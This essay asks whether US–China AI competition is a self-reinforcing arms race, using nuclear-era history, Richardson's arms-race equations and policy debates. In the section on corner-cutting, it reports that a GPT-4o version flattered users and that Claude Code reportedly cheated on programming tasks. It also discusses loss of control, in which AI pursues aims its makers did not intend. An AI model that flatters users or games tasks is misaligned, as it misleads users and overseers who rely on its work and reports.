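# Is US–China AI competition a self-reinforcing arms race? What the US–Soviet nuclear race suggests about restraint

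## What makes an arms race feed itself

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many American politicians and company heads describe this as a race their country must win. To call it an arms race is also to claim that each country's progress pushes the other to move faster and take more risk. If those responses are strong enough, the build-up accelerates instead of levelling off, and the race is self-reinforcing. People disagree over whether the AI competition works like this. The US–Soviet nuclear race, which lasted more than four decades, offers some evidence on how such races behave and what slows them.

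Whether the race feeds itself affects what a government should do. If American acceleration mostly provokes Chinese acceleration, the United States gains a lead that soon disappears, both countries have less time for safety work, and an American slowdown might slow China as well. But if China builds for reasons of its own, the United States loses ground by holding back and gets nothing in return. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and they advise the United States not to provoke it into doing so. The opposite worry is familiar from the nuclear debate, where Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) argue in *A Misleading Metaphor* that members of Congress who believe in an endless loop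 of action and reaction may be too afraid of it to make changes that deterrence requires.

The US–Soviet competition began in 1945, when the United States built and used the first atomic bombs, and ended in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Both countries then developed hydrogen bombs and moved from bomber aircraft to ballistic missiles, and from missiles with one warhead to missiles with several. From 1972 they also signed treaties that limited parts of their arsenals, and they never went to war with each other.

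Companies build most AI. As of December 2026, the main American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They are somewhat ahead of their Chinese competitors, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the chipmaker Huawei. The two governments regulate these companies and speak for them abroad. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

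### What counts as an arms race

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalition of states", arising from conflicting aims or mutual fear. Much military growth doesn't fit this definition. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without reference to any other power, and governments also buy weapons to help industry or reduce unemployment. For Huntington, in an arms race each side sets its target by looking at the other's forces. Britain did this when it set its number of capital ships, the largest warships, as a ratio to rival fleets, but it based its number of cruisers on the needs of the empire.

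Each side must therefore estimate what the other has, and the estimates are often wrong. In 1914 the Germans thought France had 121,000 more soldiers than Germany, while the French thought Germany had 134,000 more than France. Estimates of a rival's AI are likely to be worse. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

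Every army replaces old equipment, so growth alone does not distinguish an arms race from routine modernisation. In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, Colonel Richard Jennings (1974) proposed a numerical test. Armaments must rise by an average of at least 5% a year for at least three years, and the rival must show a corresponding rise within a year plus the time it needs to field the weapon. Jennings found an intense US–Soviet race from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. Measured by spending, the period from 1947 to 1973 barely meets the threshold, with growth of about 6% a year for the United States and 5% to 7% for the Soviet Union, depending on whether the announced or estimated Soviet budget is used. The test is useful because it can show that a competition is not a race. But the 5% threshold is a matter of judgement, and two budgets can rise together without either causing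 the other to rise.

Costlow and colleagues would drop the term "arms race". They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who published a widely used definition in 1971 but concluded, after 25 more years of work in the field, that nobody could define an arms race usefully or show that it works differently from other strategic rivalry. Albert Wohlstetter had already complained in 1974 that the two superpowers were moving in different directions. Gray's doubt is a good reason to use the phrase carefully, but we can investigate whether one side's programme caused the other's in a given case without agreeing on a definition. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises a more specific doubt, from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, about applying the term to AI. Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military spending on it is growing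 much more slowly than spending does in real arms races.

The word "race" also suggests a finishing line. Arms races, unlike running races, do not have one, as the historian Joseph Maiolo observes in a passage cited in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020). Some people think AI is an exception. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that such a plan assumes superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will even on nuclear-armed rivals. The plan also assumes that the advantage would come in a very rapid leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual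 gains. If both assumptions are right, a country that comes second cannot catch up the following year, the way it could with battleships, so it has far less reason to wait and see.

Arms races have no finish line, so they end in other ways. Huntington listed thirteen since 1840, the last of them between the US and the Soviet Union. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the article in 1987, its editors sorted the twelve finished races by outcome. Five had ended in war after about five years on average, three in arms-control agreements after about ten, and four had petered out after about twenty. The races that ended in war were shorter partly because war cut them off, but Huntington also thought the danger was greatest early on. The challenged state may strike before the balance shifts, or respond so late that the challenger, now ahead, fights to keep its gains. A race that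 survives this stage tends towards what Huntington called a dynamic equilibrium, in which both sides keep adding arms at a pace each has come to expect.

Huntington also thought that races to develop new kinds of weapons were less likely to end in war than races to build more of the existing kinds. Innovation tends to help the weaker side, at least for a while. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclad warships built or under construction, and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain had nineteen and France thirteen, which restored Britain's old lead of about three to two.

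### Why one side's arms move the other's

Action and reaction is the claim that one side's weapons programme causes a matching or larger one on the other side. For example, after France reorganised its army in 1889 and made far more young men liable to serve, Germany added 20,000 soldiers in 1890.

An arms race can feed itself even if neither side wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of why. When one state acts to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds. States have few defences that, like bars on the windows of a house, protect them without alarming their neighbours. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not Britain meant to.

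Two simple games describe the choice the rivals then face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI as this kind of game, in which neither country pauses for safety because it would lose relative security if its rival continued. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. An older name for this game is the stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who will all eat well if they wait at their posts for the stag, but who run after a rabbit if they suspect that somebody else is about to. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the dangers of racing would make mutual restraint the best outcome for each state.

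The games differ in only one respect, as Jervis's ranking of the outcomes makes plain:

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and the rival holds back | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both arm | Third | Third |
| It holds back and the rival arms | Worst | Worst |

Whether an arms race feeds itself depends on whether each state would rather be alone in front or have nobody racing. This is hard to tell from outside, and governments do not always ask themselves. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain if it alone built, be much worse off if Russia alone built, and spend a good deal of money to end up where it started if both built. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It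 left out the case in which neither country built, so it does not show whether Britain would have preferred that to building alone.

A state also reacts harder when it has more to lose by being slow. A state that can absorb a setback can wait to see what its rival does, which gives the rival less to fear. This was part of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

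### Richardson's equations

None of this settles whether a race levels off or runs away, because action and reaction can do either. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on weather and turbulence, began to put the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith gives the arms-race model in its usual form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

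Here x and y are the arms levels of countries A and B, t is time, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. If k is 1 per year and B has 10 units, B's arms push A to add 10 units a year. The fatigue terms a and b measure how much the cost of a country's own arms holds back further arming. The grievances g and h cover whatever would make a country arm or disarm regardless of either country's arms level. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described them as feelings "not about arms but about the treaty-situation". They are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one.

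Suppose A acquires one extra unit and keeps it. B builds until its own fatigue cancels the extra push, which happens after l/b units. Each of those units then pushes A up by k/a, so one trip round the loop turns 1 unit into kl/ab units. If ab is larger than kl, each round of responses is smaller than the one before, and the two countries settle. If kl is larger than ab, each round is bigger, and nothing in the equations stops the growth. If the products are equal, any positive grievance on both sides still produces endless growth, but at a steady pace. For a race that settles, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derives resting levels of (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) for A and (lg + ah)/(ab − kl) for B.

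If two identical countries have k = l = 1, g = h = 10 and strong fatigue (a = b = 2), then ab is 4, kl is 1, and each arsenal levels off at (20 + 10)/(4 − 1) = 10. If the countries ignored each other, with k and l at zero, each would stop at 5. The rivalry doubles both arsenals, but the race is not self-reinforcing, because it still levels off. Evidence that two countries react to each other is therefore not enough to show a runaway race.

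Now weaken fatigue to a = b = 0.8 and leave the rest alone. Then ab is 0.64, less than kl, and there is no positive resting level. While the two countries are equal, each one's arms change at the rate 0.2x + 10. As the arsenals grow the constant 10 matters less and less, and growth approaches 20% a year, which doubles the total about every 3.5 years. Starting from nothing, the two cases run as follows:

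| Years | Arms of each side, a = b = 2 | Arms of each side, a = b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 319 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 2,680 |

The columns are very different after ten years, but a race close to the threshold is much harder to classify. With a = b = 1.1, each country's arsenal eventually levels off at 100, but it has reached only 39 after five years and 63 after ten. An observer midway through that decade would see both arsenals growing and could easily conclude that they would never level off.

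In an unstable system, the strong reactions that drive a build-up can also drive disarmament, depending on where the two countries start. If reaction stays at 1 and fatigue at 0.8, but both grievances are −10, meaning that each country is content with things as they stand, the balance point is 50. If each country starts with 60 units, both build without limit, even though neither has any quarrel with the other. If each starts with 40, every cut encourages another and both reach zero in about eight years. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g and h) is really defensiveness (k and l). To make sense of arms levels below zero, he also let x stand for arms minus trade with the other side. On that reading, two countries with real grievances can end up cooperating if they trade enough to begin with.

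Whether an arms race runs away depends a good deal on what each country reacts to. In the equations above, a country reacts to its rival's whole arsenal, out of fear of what those arms could do. It might instead react only to the gap between the rival's arsenal and its own. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* finds that a race of this kind always settles, however strong the reaction, as long as there is any fatigue. With the numbers from the runaway case, two countries that respond only to the gap stop at 12.5 each. Richardson thought this kind of rivalry had some effect but could not be the main factor, because arms races do occur.

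### What the equations leave out

Nobody can measure the constants directly. Richardson tried the model on military spending before the First World War, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Their combined budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the increase grew each year, as the model predicts for an unstable race. If the two alliances had the same coefficients, the estimate of k − a from these four points is about 0.73 per year. This doesn't determine k and a separately, since a reaction (k) of 1 with fatigue (a) of 0.27 fits exactly as well as a reaction of 5 with fatigue of 4.27.

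The estimated fatigue term is also hard to interpret. Smith says it could measure exhaustion from the cost (Richardson's meaning), the speed at which a country approaches a level of arms it had already chosen, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation looks the same in each case, so a build-up that slows because the planners have the arms they wanted is easy to mistake for one that slows because the money is running out.

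Accelerating growth in arms could also come from a powerful arms industry inside each country, or from a shared response to a third country, without the two rivals reacting to each other. Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical work find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. The model fit India and Pakistan better than most rivals between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down about when both became nuclear powers. This is weak support for the model as a description of any actual race. The model is still useful for distinguishing whether rivals react to each other from whether they react strongly enough to overcome what restrains them.

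The largest omission is choice. Richardson called the treatment "a caricature", and elsewhere said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A longer version from 1939 adds a term for submissiveness, since governments build arms to intimidate their rivals as well as to defend themselves, but it still leaves out the planning that real governments do. A government that foresees twenty years of doubling may look for an agreement, or may attack while it still can. If it expects a decisive advantage to go to whoever gets there first, it may spend far more than its rival's present strength would provoke, because it is responding to something the rival has not built yet.

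## The case for racing to stay ahead of China

Many American leaders argue that the first country to build very advanced AI may gain a decisive advantage, that China will pursue it whatever the United States does, and that a world in which Beijing had the leading AI would be worse. Some also value a lead because a country well ahead could slow down for safety without being overtaken, or bargain for international rules.

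People who accept all of this still disagree about policy. Some want to win outright, some want to keep a lead over China, and some mainly want to deny China the chips it needs.

### What staying ahead means

Official US policy is to win the AI race outright. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. Its reasons are largely commercial. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It therefore recommends that the government cut regulation, help companies build data centres faster, and sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software.

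President Trump describes higher stakes. When a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that he wanted to stay ahead of China and that winning would help address the risks (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month he claimed that the winner will gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, 2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). A week later he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The new term covers AI in general, so an official who uses it does not necessarily mean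 a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

Keeping a lead over China is a more modest aim. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepts "some guardrails" as long as the United States does not lose its edge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an interview with ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology, and almost nothing would hold either back. A country with a comfortable lead has more freedom to stop and check its work.

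Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a lead for a different purpose. In the AI strategy he issued in January 2026 for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), he expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", with no point at which anyone wins. He refers to adversaries but never names China. He wants the armed forces to be using new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, creates a board that can waive internal rules, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He acknowledges that speed carries risks, but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its makers intend.) Hegseth has to assume only that faster adoption wins battles, which is a much weaker premise than that the first country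 to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest.

One way to stay ahead is to slow China down by denying it chips. Amodei is the best-known advocate of this among company heads. He told Axios, according to Finviz, that the United States was years ahead in chips and could cut off the supply, which would give it "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers. The Action Plan also favours this approach, and recommends checking where advanced chips end up, extending export controls to the components of chipmaking machines, and pressing allies to adopt the same controls.

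These aims can conflict. In January 2026 Trump was easing a ban so that the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Amodei as comparing this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". One argument for such sales is that they spread American influence by making other countries dependent on American technology. Amodei disputed it at the same conference, Analytics India Magazine reports, saying sales could shrink the American lead. Selling chips to China may help if winning means having the largest market share, but it probably hurts if winning means having the best models. Amodei and Trump both said they were keeping America ahead, but by September 2026 Amodei wanted American companies to slow down and China to get no powerful chips, while Trump wanted no slowdown and had already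 loosened the chip ban.

### Would AI bring a decisive advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a decisive advantage in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He compares such an advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to do decades of weapons research in a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could create an equally large gap.

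He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI systems can also improve themselves very quickly, which he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

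The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project-like programme later in 2024, and Aschenbrenner too wanted the government to take over the leading laboratories. The administration that took office in January 2025 instead relied on private companies and promised to remove obstacles for them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls replaced the security drive he expected. Loosening those controls is hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead could be decisive.

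The political scientist James Fearon rejects the idea of a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed states. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. If a thousandfold advantage in wealth doesn't overcome a small nuclear force, the extra wealth from AI may not either.

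The leader could escape retaliation only with a first strike that destroys all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 13%, and on average two would survive. Fearon adds that nobody could test such a plan in realistic conditions, so even a very intelligent AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

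Hacking might get round this arithmetic, because a single flaw in a shared command system could disable every weapon at once. Fearon suggests isolating those systems from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper. A hack's effect would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The weaker side could respond to a perfect missile defence by sending more missiles and decoys, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling bombs into the country or hiding them on the seabed. Worry about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop. None of these countermeasures requires the weaker side to have advanced AI.

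One reply is that countermeasures take time, which self-improving AI might not allow. Aschenbrenner, writing before Fearon, made a similar argument with his scenario of decisive gains within months. Fearon partly agrees, conceding that how quickly a state responds depends on its politics and organisation, and that AI able to clear a country's own networks of intruders while disabling the enemy's might greatly strengthen a conventional attack in the short run.

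But the attacker faces delays too. It has to build factories for drones and interceptors, and its army has to learn to use them. Meanwhile, the defender can start isolating command systems and hiding warheads now. Rapid self-improvement therefore matters most for attacks carried out entirely through software. There is some evidence that such attacks are becoming more dangerous. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites his company's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI can put the financial system and critical infrastructure at risk. But those systems are mostly connected to the internet, and a well-isolated nuclear command system is a much harder target.

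Fearon is more convincing about invading or disarming a nuclear power, since the leading country would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan. But believing in a decisive advantage can still be dangerous. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to become safe from retaliation might attack first.

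A lead could also matter a great deal without being decisive. Fearon expects early users of AI to gain an advantage in conventional war, perhaps enough to seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. He mentions the possibility that China could try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. How much a country loses by coming second depends on details that slogans about the race leave out. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the leader must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

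### Would China build it anyway?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete. He wrote that its best AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, that it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that it could steal whatever algorithms it lacked.

Aschenbrenner thought China would make an all-out effort once its leaders had seen AI capabilities leap every year, revenues soar and companies start building trillion-dollar computing clusters. American companies were doing most of this, so he was largely predicting that China would react to American progress, rather than race whatever the United States did.

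Halting AI development is unattractive for the United States if China would continue at any speed, and even Bauschard, a critic of the race, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China goes on. Going as fast as possible requires a stronger argument. Supporters have to show either that China would move about as fast if the United States slowed down, or that the benefit of the lead gained outweighs the Chinese acceleration it provokes.

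### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and robots that always obey would remove that check. He admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the Party's claim on Taiwan. Amodei was more concerned with China's power abroad when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly good model in January 2025. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes his concern that China could take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". The White House complains more narrowly that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and that Chinese models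 may repeat Party talking points.

These are good reasons to prefer an American lead as long as American institutions can control what their own government does with it, which is not certain. Amodei himself warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench its power, and he wants democracies to pass laws against this now. Fearon writes that if AI could confer godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for a country to trust even its own leaders with them. Preferring an American lead also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, and if nobody can, it matters much less which country gets there first.

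### Spending the lead

To use its lead to make AI safer, a country has to know roughly how far ahead it is, recognise when its systems are becoming dangerous, and slow down while its rival is still behind. Aschenbrenner suggests a delay of perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. If China kept to its previous pace, a six-month pause would cut a two-year American lead to 18 months, but it would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. China could also close the gap during the pause by stealing American models, or by distillation, which means training its own models on the American models' outputs. This is why Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories to tighten their security first.

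A pause today would sacrifice little, but researchers may not yet know which dangers to work on. The dangers would be clearest during the intelligence explosion, but by then, on Aschenbrenner's own account, a few months could decide who dominates the world. He rejects an early treaty with China because the temptation to break it would be too great. An American president considering a pause would face the same temptation.

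The American lead also belongs to several competing companies, so no single company can use it to slow American development. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Those steps do not bind Anthropic's competitors, but a law could slow every American developer at once.

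Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the US lead. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports his remark on 26 September that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". A lead may give a country room to work on safety, but only if its leader is willing to give up some of that lead, and in September 2026 Trump was not.

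Using the lead to bargain raises a different problem. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option. But he also expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first during this period, and China would have good reason to doubt a promise from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. The early signs are poor on both sides. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile Chinese response. Trump, who had just finished a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping, said he would rather not cooperate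 with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent for the bargain. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they did not build bombs. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, nearly two decades after the first Soviet test, and it let the Soviet Union keep its weapons. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused.

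## The case that racing makes both countries less safe

The case for racing assumes that the United States can reach superintelligence first, that China will not go to war to stop it, and that Americans will control what they build. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race puts all three assumptions in doubt. In a loss of control, advanced AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can correct it. This would harm the winner of the race as much as the loser.

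Some of these dangers grow with each round of a race, because one country's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. Others come with the decision to race and change little afterwards. Slowing a race that has already begun is worthwhile if most of the danger is the kind that grows, but if most of it is fixed from the start, countries can avoid much of it only by not racing at all.

### A lead that may not last

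At most one country can come first, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States. If both countries speed up by the same amount, each spends more while its risk of losing stays roughly the same.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead to dominate. A decisive advantage could require AI many generations better than the rival's. The gap tends to stay small, since improvements at the frontier may become harder to find and followers can catch up through distillation or theft. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on an influential five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would protect them from a top-priority operation by a powerful state.

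An intelligence explosion could open a much larger gap. But it would also leave people very little time to check what their AI systems were doing, and a country has a decisive advantage only if its own people still control the AI. The winning government is therefore especially likely to lose control in the scenario where winning is worth most.

### Less time to make AI safe

Racing increases the risk of losing control of AI mainly by giving safety researchers less time. Suppose, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Developers then replace each model twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. If each generation of models would otherwise have stayed at the frontier for a year, researchers have two and a half years instead of five to prepare for the sixth generation. Unsolved problems carry over to a more capable system,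 and further acceleration cuts the time again.

Many supporters of racing reply that safety research needs the most advanced models, because findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a faster race still gives researchers less time with every model, including the most advanced, and that rivals have strong reasons to use their staff and AI systems to get ahead rather than to do safety research. If AI does most of the safety research, the share of compute a company sets aside for it may matter more than the number of months available, but competition pushes that share down too.

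Safety tests also lose much of their value in a race. A test can show that a model is becoming more capable than its developer knows how to handle, but this helps only if the developer can then stop, and a company that can't risk falling behind will continue despite the result.

Other precautions are political, and better AI does little to speed them up. Legislatures need time to debate, and governments need time to negotiate an agreement that would remove the loser's reason to attack the winner. Even a perfect technical method for making AI do what its makers intend would not stop a dictator from using AI to seize power.

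Racing also encourages secrecy. Each country hides its research so the other cannot copy it, which makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety and for the public to see the risks. Secrecy tends to grow as a race goes on, because a government that can't see its rival's progress may assume the worst and push harder, which gives it more to hide.

Even so, countries have a reason to share safety methods, since no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI system. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI is a harder case, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product or a better weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive.

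### Rivalry as a reason to drop rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how politicians and companies use the AI race to argue against regulation. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice," the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring.

His main American example is a bill the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned about authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. In March OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined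 to overtake us by 2030". Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy.

These examples show that people cite China when they argue against rules, but not that China is their real reason, since companies usually want fewer rules anyway. The argument also sometimes fails, as it did with the ten-year ban, which never became law.

Abiri also argues that it makes no sense to drop rules and give up safety permanently for a lead that lasts months. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A supporter of racing could answer that a narrow gap makes any delay more dangerous. Which of them is right depends on why the gap narrowed. If Chinese companies mostly copied American advances, faster American progress gives them more to copy, but if they mostly made their own, an American slowdown could put China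 in front.

Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which on the whole had only small effects on competitiveness. A rule that delayed an AI model by six months might cost its developer more than an emissions standard costs a carmaker. He is more persuasive about security. Without checks on who orders synthetic DNA, or on what people can learn from a model about making a pathogen, a country makes its own population easier to attack, whatever lead it has over China.

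In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives more direct evidence about companies, describing corner-cutting that was already happening in 2025. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Such clauses can lead to more and more rushing, because once one company relaxes its safeguards, the others' policies allow them to do the same.

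Brundage also notes that by 2025 outside experts typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, he argues, companies would have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming tasks. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence that competition shortened testing, although Brundage does not quote any company saying so.

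In government, Hegseth's AI strategy openly allows imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. A RAND exercise suggests how this attitude could spread in an emergency. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who expected the first country with human-level AI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Competition doesn't always have this effect, though. Musk and Altman backed Amodei's call for slower progress even though they run competing companies.

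Brundage's examples all come from American companies, so commercial rivalry would probably cause much of this haste even if China had no AI industry. Competition with China matters more to the US government's response, because fear of China is a prominent argument against a law that would slow all the companies down. Commercial rivalry has no real equivalent to the military dangers of a race.

Another objection is that safety can help a country win, because accidents and misuse reduce the benefits it gets from AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that managing risk should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, the pressure on armies to deploy unsafe AI depends on how much performance they give up for safety and how much they value reliable and predictable systems.

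Competition probably rewards safety when failures are quick, visible and bad for the developer. OpenAI, for example, had a strong commercial reason to withdraw a model that flattered its users. It has much less reason to spend heavily on preventing a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, such as losing control of an AI system.

### Automation and doubt

Military automation can also reinforce itself. If one army's systems can choose a target and fire within seconds, an opponent that waits for a human decision may lose its weapons first, so it has a reason to automate too. Brundage worries about a "flash war", by analogy with the sudden stock-market crash of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that they did serious damage before any leader understood what was happening, and a telephone hotline might be too slow to stop them. The effect has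 a limit, because once machines act faster than people can follow, making them even faster reduces human control only a little more.

By contrast, the Cold War's proxy conflicts never turned into a direct war between the superpowers, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes this partly to leaders having hours to make decisions and ways of talking to each other. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. A weaker state that was losing ground might automate its launch decisions to make sure it could retaliate, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

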